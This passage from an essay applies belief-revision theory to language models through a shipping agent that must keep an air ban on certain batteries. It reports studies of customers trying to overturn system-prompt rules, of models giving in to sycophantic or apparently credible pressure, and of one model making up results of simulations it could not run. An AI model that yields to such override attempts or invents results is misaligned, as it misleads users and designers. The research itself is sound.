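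The training in BeliefTrack carried over better. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for the overlap between its list of surviving hypotheses and the correct list. A model trained on rules also improved on circuits, and it resisted noise that was absent from its training. The two studies used different methods and models, so the reason for the better transfer is uncertain. Both BeliefTrack tasks ask for the same kind of list, which may have helped. Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained to filter out too much could become less responsive to legitimate feedback.

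### Marking a statement as non-negotiable

Developers already have a convention for instructions that users may not override. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset, ranks messages by their source: the system prompt comes first, then the developer, the user, and the output of tools. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the responses that the i-th source permits. Going down the ranking, the permitted responses are:

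Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

Makinson's screened revision can be applied to responses instead of beliefs. A model would then follow instructions that are compatible with higher-priority ones and ignore the rest. For example, a customer could not override a system prompt that forbids air bookings for type L batteries.

Real models approximate the rule. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations. On average, they followed the system prompt in 84.6% of its conflicts with a user, and followed the user's request in 69.6% of its conflicts with an instruction in a tool's output. Overall scores varied widely between configurations, from 32.9% to 97.8%. Stricter wording helped some models and not others. Each task had a single user message, so these figures don't cover users who keep trying over several messages.

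When neither of two statements ranks above the other, their order matters. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that when two constraints in one instruction conflict, models are more likely to follow the later one. The Success postulate also favors the latest input, so it would favor a customer's message over the designer's, which always comes first.

Obeying a rule is also different from believing a fact. Sutradhar and Roger ran the closest test of a fact marked as given. Their specially trained models withstood objections more often than an ordinary model given the fact only in its prompt. They also used questions that assume the opposite. For instance, the prompt places New York City high in the Himalayas, and a user asks for the best ferry routes to see its skyline. Because their facts were false and the objections were true, a model might defend a real regulation better.

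A denial's effect depends on its apparent source, as it does with facts trained into the weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested the same false claim with different sources. Models changed their answers far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was presented only as the user's belief, and the official output of a lookup tool had an especially strong effect. This resembles credibility-limited revision, except that the model responds to the claim's source, whereas the designer would want it to check the claim's content against the ban.

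Even the strongest models do not have commitments that hold against every challenge. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found that newer models resisted social pressure that had worked on models a few months older, but gave in to philosophical arguments about the limits of what they could know from their training.

An instruction alone is therefore weak protection for the battery ban. The sentence "the ban stands whatever the customer says" is only one of the pieces of text that affect the model's answer, and the evidence from Park and colleagues and from BeliefTrack suggests that describing the right way to revise beliefs does little to produce it. If device A is barred for its battery and its weight, the model may clear it after the customer withdraws the statement about the battery, even if the customer never mentions the ban. A designer who relies on a prompt should test the chosen model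 with such withdrawals, denials and false tool outputs, and have a separate program check each booking before it goes through.

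## Do these norms apply to models whose beliefs are graded and unstable?

If a language model working as a shipping agent tells one customer that type L batteries may not be shipped by air and tells the next that they may, it violates Consistency only if both answers express the same set of beliefs. Some researchers doubt that a language model has such a set. A model also attaches probabilities to its answers, which AGM leaves out, and it can't work out every consequence of what it accepts, as AGM assumes. Any of these differences might mean that the AGM postulates don't apply to the model or that it needs other norms.

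### Simulators and databases

Hase and colleagues discuss two descriptions of language models in which the model has no beliefs for an edit to revise. One treats the model as a simulator of the many authors it learned from. Those authors disagree, so the model writes as whichever author the context suggests, and any beliefs belong to that author. An edit that adds the claim that type L batteries are barred doesn't specify whose beliefs should change. It might affect what the model writes as a compliance officer but not what it writes as a hobbyist on a forum.

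The other description treats the model as a database, which stores what people put into it and has no aim of being consistent. If two entries conflict, whoever built it is at fault.

Even if one of these descriptions is right, the postulates are still useful to the designer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alchourrón and Makinson had worked together on changes in legal codes before AGM. A legal code has no beliefs, but a legislator who adds a section still has to decide which older ones to remove. A designer can likewise adopt Consistency or Success as a specification for a model, but can't assume that the model will move towards consistency by itself.

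The simulator view also makes failures harder to diagnose. If an inserted ban has no effect on bookings, the editing method may have failed, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may be imitating authors who never heard of the ban.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model can keep a single choice fixed. The model secretly picks an item from a list and answers yes-or-no questions about it, while the researchers track which item it currently favors. Besides plain contradictions, the paper defines a failure in which the answers stay consistent but the item changes. If every answer so far fits both a penguin and an ostrich, the transcript won't reveal a switch from one to the other.

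### Norms that depend on training

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that whether these norms apply to a model depends on how it was trained. They distinguish between an irrational agent, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, who violates a norm, and an arational object, such as a toaster, to which the norms don't apply.

Their argument starts from the idea that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but nothing is wrong with merely imagining it. A model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs in this sense, even if it represents the world internally, because those representations only need to help it predict the text. A false but simpler picture of the world might help more than a true one. Much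 of the text is also contradictory, so a model that reproduces the contradictions is doing what it was trained to do.

If human raters reward truthful answers during further training, truth becomes part of the purpose of the model's internal states. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera feed, or training text chosen for its truth, could have the same effect. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model whose states have this purpose ought to be consistent.

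The argument is weakest in its reliance on raters, who reward what they believe to be true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. Raters also reward helpfulness and brevity, and nobody knows how far such training turns a text predictor into something that aims at truth. If a designer also trains a model to keep b whatever the evidence, the resulting state serves its purpose even when b is false, so by the criterion of aiming at truth it looks more like a rule than a belief.

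Hofweber and colleagues apply to current models only the norms that concern beliefs held at a single time. Norms for changing beliefs presuppose evidence, and they find it unclear what counts as evidence for a language model. They regard a weight edit as something that happens to the model, not as a response to reasons.

On this argument, only some of the AGM postulates would still apply after an edit. Closure and Consistency would, because they describe only the resulting beliefs. Success, Inclusion and Vacuity would not, because they compare the result with the input or the earlier beliefs. A model that ended up believing a, b, c and the rule would therefore be at fault, but one that forgot the capital of France during the edit would not be. The argument is less convincing for an agent that looks up and reads a regulator's notice, since the notice plays much the same role as evidence does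 for a person.

Even where a norm applies, a contradiction is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed to be consistent or may have correctly learned from inconsistent text. Telling which happened requires training text whose consistency is known, which is one reason Hase and colleagues built the artificial world for their Bayesian benchmark.

### Consequences that no model works out

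Closure requires an agent to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Levi's reply, that a belief set lists the agent's commitments, suggests a test: show the model a derivation of "device A may not fly" from a, b and the rule, and see whether it accepts the conclusion or withdraws a premise, as it should. A model that had only overlooked the consequence can now do either, so limited reasoning doesn't excuse a model that keeps all the premises and still rejects the conclusion.

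Belief bases solve part of the problem, because a program can store one and a contradiction in it does less damage. There are many inconsistent bases but only one inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence, so an agent that reaches that set can't recover what it believed before. The base {a, b, c, rule} is inconsistent but still lists four separate claims, so the agent can repair it by dropping the most dispensable one, an operation called consolidation. The agent can also add b first and restore consistency afterwards. This order suits a language model, which receives a prompt before it can check the prompt against anything.

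The standard operations on belief bases still assume that the agent reasons perfectly. One method, kernel contraction, finds every minimal set of stored sentences that implies the unwanted one and removes at least one sentence from each. If the agent misses one of these sets, its remaining sentences may still imply the one it meant to give up.

One could replace the consequence operation Cn with whatever the agent can derive in, say, three steps. This violates two of AGM's conditions on a logic. Supraclassicality fails because some classical consequences take more than three steps. Iteration fails because applying the operation to its own results reaches conclusions up to six steps away. Without these conditions, the AGM theorems no longer apply automatically.

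An agent also has limited time to revise its beliefs. Hase and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to stop thinking about a puzzling observation after a while, and that comparisons of editing methods should control for the amount of computation used. For the battery model, a sensible compromise is to list the consequences that matter, such as bookings, customs forms and delivery estimates, and check them after every change.

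### Measuring a model's credence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Language models assign probabilities to the next token, not to claims, so Hofweber and colleagues propose a bridge that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", to get as(p). Do the same for disagreement to get ds(p). The credence is:

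cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the model has a 0.60 probability of agreeing that type L batteries are barred, a 0.15 probability of disagreeing, and otherwise avoids the question. Its credence is then 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.8. Dividing by the sum prevents evasive answers from counting as doubt. The measure covers only the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it fails for a model that lies.

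The definition doesn't guarantee that the credences in p and ¬p add up to 1. That is a norm, and Hofweber and colleagues support it with a theorem that James Joyce published in 1998. Measure inaccuracy by the Brier score, the sum of the squared distances between credences and truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose the model has a credence of 0.8 in b and 0.4 in ¬b:

| Credences in b and ¬b | Score if b is true | Score if b is false |
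|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the truth about the ban. Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever the truth is, so an agent that aims at truth has a reason to obey those laws.

Hofweber and colleagues also take a higher credence to mean that the belief is harder to give up. The experiments with implanted facts suggest that this is not always true, since prompted models readily asserted a fact and then often abandoned it in debate.

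### Protection as certainty

A Bayesian agent that learns E changes its probability for b to:

P(b | E) = P(b ∧ E) / P(E)

If P(b) = 1, the cases where E is true and b is false have probability 0, so P(b ∧ E) equals P(E) and P(b | E) is again 1. No evidence with a positive probability can lower it. A probability below 1 has no such guarantee. If the model starts at 0.999 and receives three independent reports, each ten times as likely if the ban doesn't exist than if it does, its probability that the ban exists falls to about 0.5.

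If the agent is certain of b, updating on ¬b would mean dividing 0 by 0, so the update is undefined. But a shipping agent observes only that a customer has written that the ban is a myth, which can happen whether or not the ban exists. The agent can update on that observation, keep the probability of b at 1 and conclude that the customer is wrong. AGM's Success postulate cannot distinguish learning ¬b from learning that someone has asserted it, because it takes the content of the message as the input.

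Some philosophers treat conditional probability as basic, so that an agent can update on events to which it gave probability 0. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) adopts this approach for its tests of language models. Updating on such events is then no longer undefined, but a belief b that had probability 1 also loses its protection, because an agent that takes ¬b as its evidence gives b a probability of 0.

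Spohn developed ranking theory as a qualitative counterpart to probability theory. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, describe a function κ that grades disbelief in whole numbers. A rank of 0 means that the agent doesn't disbelieve the claim, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. The agent believes p when κ(¬p) is above 0. Two rules do most of the work:

κ(p ∨ q) = min(κ(p), κ(q))

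κ(q | p) = κ(p ∧ q) − κ(p), if κ(p) is finite

A protected fact b is one whose negation, ¬b, has infinite rank. Subtracting a finite number from infinity leaves infinity, so no input of finite rank can weaken b. As in the Bayesian case, learning ¬b is undefined, so the designer still needs a rule for refusing ¬b as an input.

Claims that aren't protected can gain or lose ground gradually. Suppose b and the rule are protected, and each customer who says that device A may fly (c) improves the standing of c by one rank:

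| World | At first | After three claims | After four claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, not c | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not a, b, c | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| not a, b, not c | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| all others | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

After three claims, the model is uncertain whether the label or the customers are right. After four, it believes that device A has no type L battery and is allowed to fly, but its confidence in the ban and the rule has not weakened.

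If an agent gives up beliefs as the theory prescribes, its behavior over pairs of successive contractions determines all its ranks, apart from the choice of unit. In principle, a tester could measure a model's ranks this way if the model behaved regularly enough.

### A hundred nearly certain facts

Probability and entrenchment treat long conjunctions differently, as the earlier example of twenty claims showed. If a designer inserts 100 independent facts and the model holds each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.37. Under ranking theory, as under entrenchment, a model that holds each fact equally firmly holds their conjunction just as firmly. If the denial of each fact has rank 5, then "at least one of these is false" also has rank 5.

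If we combine the approaches by saying that a model believes whatever has a probability of at least 0.95, its beliefs are not closed under conjunction. It believes each of the 100 facts but not the conjunction of any six, which has a probability of about 0.94. Kern-Isberner and colleagues therefore reject such thresholds as an account of belief. In their own theory, beliefs remain consistent and closed under conjunction however high the rank required for belief.

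Whether a model should allow for errors in its protected facts depends on the question. If a designer copies 100 dosage limits from a handbook and gets one entry in 100 wrong on average, the list probably contains an error, so a model asked whether to audit the list should answer yes. But if a nurse's question depends on six of the limits, the designer wants the model to apply all six together.

The conflict disappears for facts held with certainty. A conjunction of facts with probability 1 has probability 1, and if the negation of each fact has infinite rank, the negation of their conjunction does too. For facts that are non-negotiable by design, the frameworks differ in how they treat the other premises. A Bayesian model that is certain of b and the rule but gives the label a probability of 0.97 can conclude only that device A is barred with a probability of at least 0.97, and someone has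 to decide whether that is enough to refuse a booking. Under ranking theory, the model believes the label, so it believes that the device may not fly.

Ranking theory, or a protected core without numbers, therefore suits such facts better. Probability is better for premises whose errors must be weighed against costs. Both frameworks express protection as certainty, though, and a designer may want a rule obeyed without being certain that it is still in force. In that case it is more honest to leave the belief graded and have a separate program refuse the bookings.

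### Do models' probabilities move as Bayes requires?

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models that had only learned to predict text. They measured, for instance, how much the remark "I prefer reading social observers" shifted a model from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favorite author. They compared this with the shift that Bayes' theorem requires, given the probability the model assigned to a fan of each author making the remark. The correlation between actual and required shifts tended to rise with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. The larger models thus tended to be more coherent, even though norms of coherence don't apply to any of these models on Hofweber and colleagues' account.

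Every model updated too little on the evidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was 0.46, so evidence that should multiply the odds by ten multiplied them by about three. Noise in the measured likelihoods would also flatten the slope, so it may explain part of the shortfall.

Kim and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are old models by now. They asked questions with and without evidence and had the models state their confidence. These are GPT-4o's averages on science questions:

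| Evidence in the prompt | Stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73.0% |
| A correct explanation | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| A false explanation | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| An explanation of something else | 0.861 | 70.0% |

Supporting evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence when it should have left it unchanged, though text from an entirely different field lowered it less. The result for false explanations is harder to interpret, because the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave, and that answer could change. On arithmetic problems, false explanations raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model may have adopted the wrong answer, which the explanations supported.

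Bayesian agents also can't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. If the model now gives the ban a probability of 0.9, its possible probabilities after the next piece of evidence must also average 0.9, weighted by the probability it assigns to each possible piece. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes this condition, called the martingale property, and cites 2024 experiments in which language models violated it.

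Newer models update much better when they can reason. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, and gave models all the probabilities they needed. The models updated poorly without reasoning, but with it Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as an exact Bayesian program did. When the calculation had no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results of simulations it couldn't run, but it came close to the right answer once it could execute code. These results establish that models can calculate a Bayesian update from stated numbers, but not that their own beliefs about batteries change in that way.

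### One conversation or many

Filbry and colleagues also asked for probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers broke basic rules, for example by giving a film a higher chance of scoring above 95% than of scoring above 90%. When they asked each question in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule failed in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30. Filbry and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the rules but have no persistent set of beliefs to apply them to.

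Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used separate calls too, but included the same records in every prompt. To see what he tested, suppose a model gives the ban a probability of 0.9, and gives device A a 0.05 chance of being allowed to fly if the ban exists and 0.95 if it doesn't. Its overall probability that the device may fly should then be:

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

A model that answers 0.5 when asked directly hasn't reasoned from the ban. Potash found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculated answers by less than two percentage points on average. Other models had larger gaps, particularly on claims that combined several parts, and for some of them the gaps persisted when he reworded the questions. Shared records may explain why the best models were consistent across calls, although these models were also newer than those in the other study. In all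 seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors, so a designer can use the same comparison to look for likely errors without knowing the right answers.

The wording around a question can also affect how coherent a model's probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about stock returns and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting contradictions among their probabilities. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase this profit tenfold. They also note that a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent. A false protected fact could therefore pass every test of this kind.

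### Stated confidence, token probabilities and decisions

A model can express 80% confidence in the answer "barred" by giving it a probability of 0.8, or by writing "barred, I am 80% sure" with a probability of 1. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit may change the wrong one. If an edit raises the probability of "barred" to 0.95, the model may still add that it is unsure, and nobody knows whether the output probability or the stated confidence better reflects what a model has learned.

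A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can respond differently to the same evidence. When Kim and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence, for example by attributing it to an authority or an anonymous post, better evidence raised the models' stated confidence and the agreement among their repeated answers, but not their token probabilities. A tester using Hofweber and colleagues' measure, which relies on token probabilities, might therefore conclude that a model ignores its sources even though its stated confidence depends on them.

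A shipping agent's bookings matter more than either number. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information, adding the decision would not help predict who was ill. It did help, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models. In the battery case, a tester could compare the agent's stated probability that each parcel contains a type L battery with whether the agent refuses to fly that parcel.
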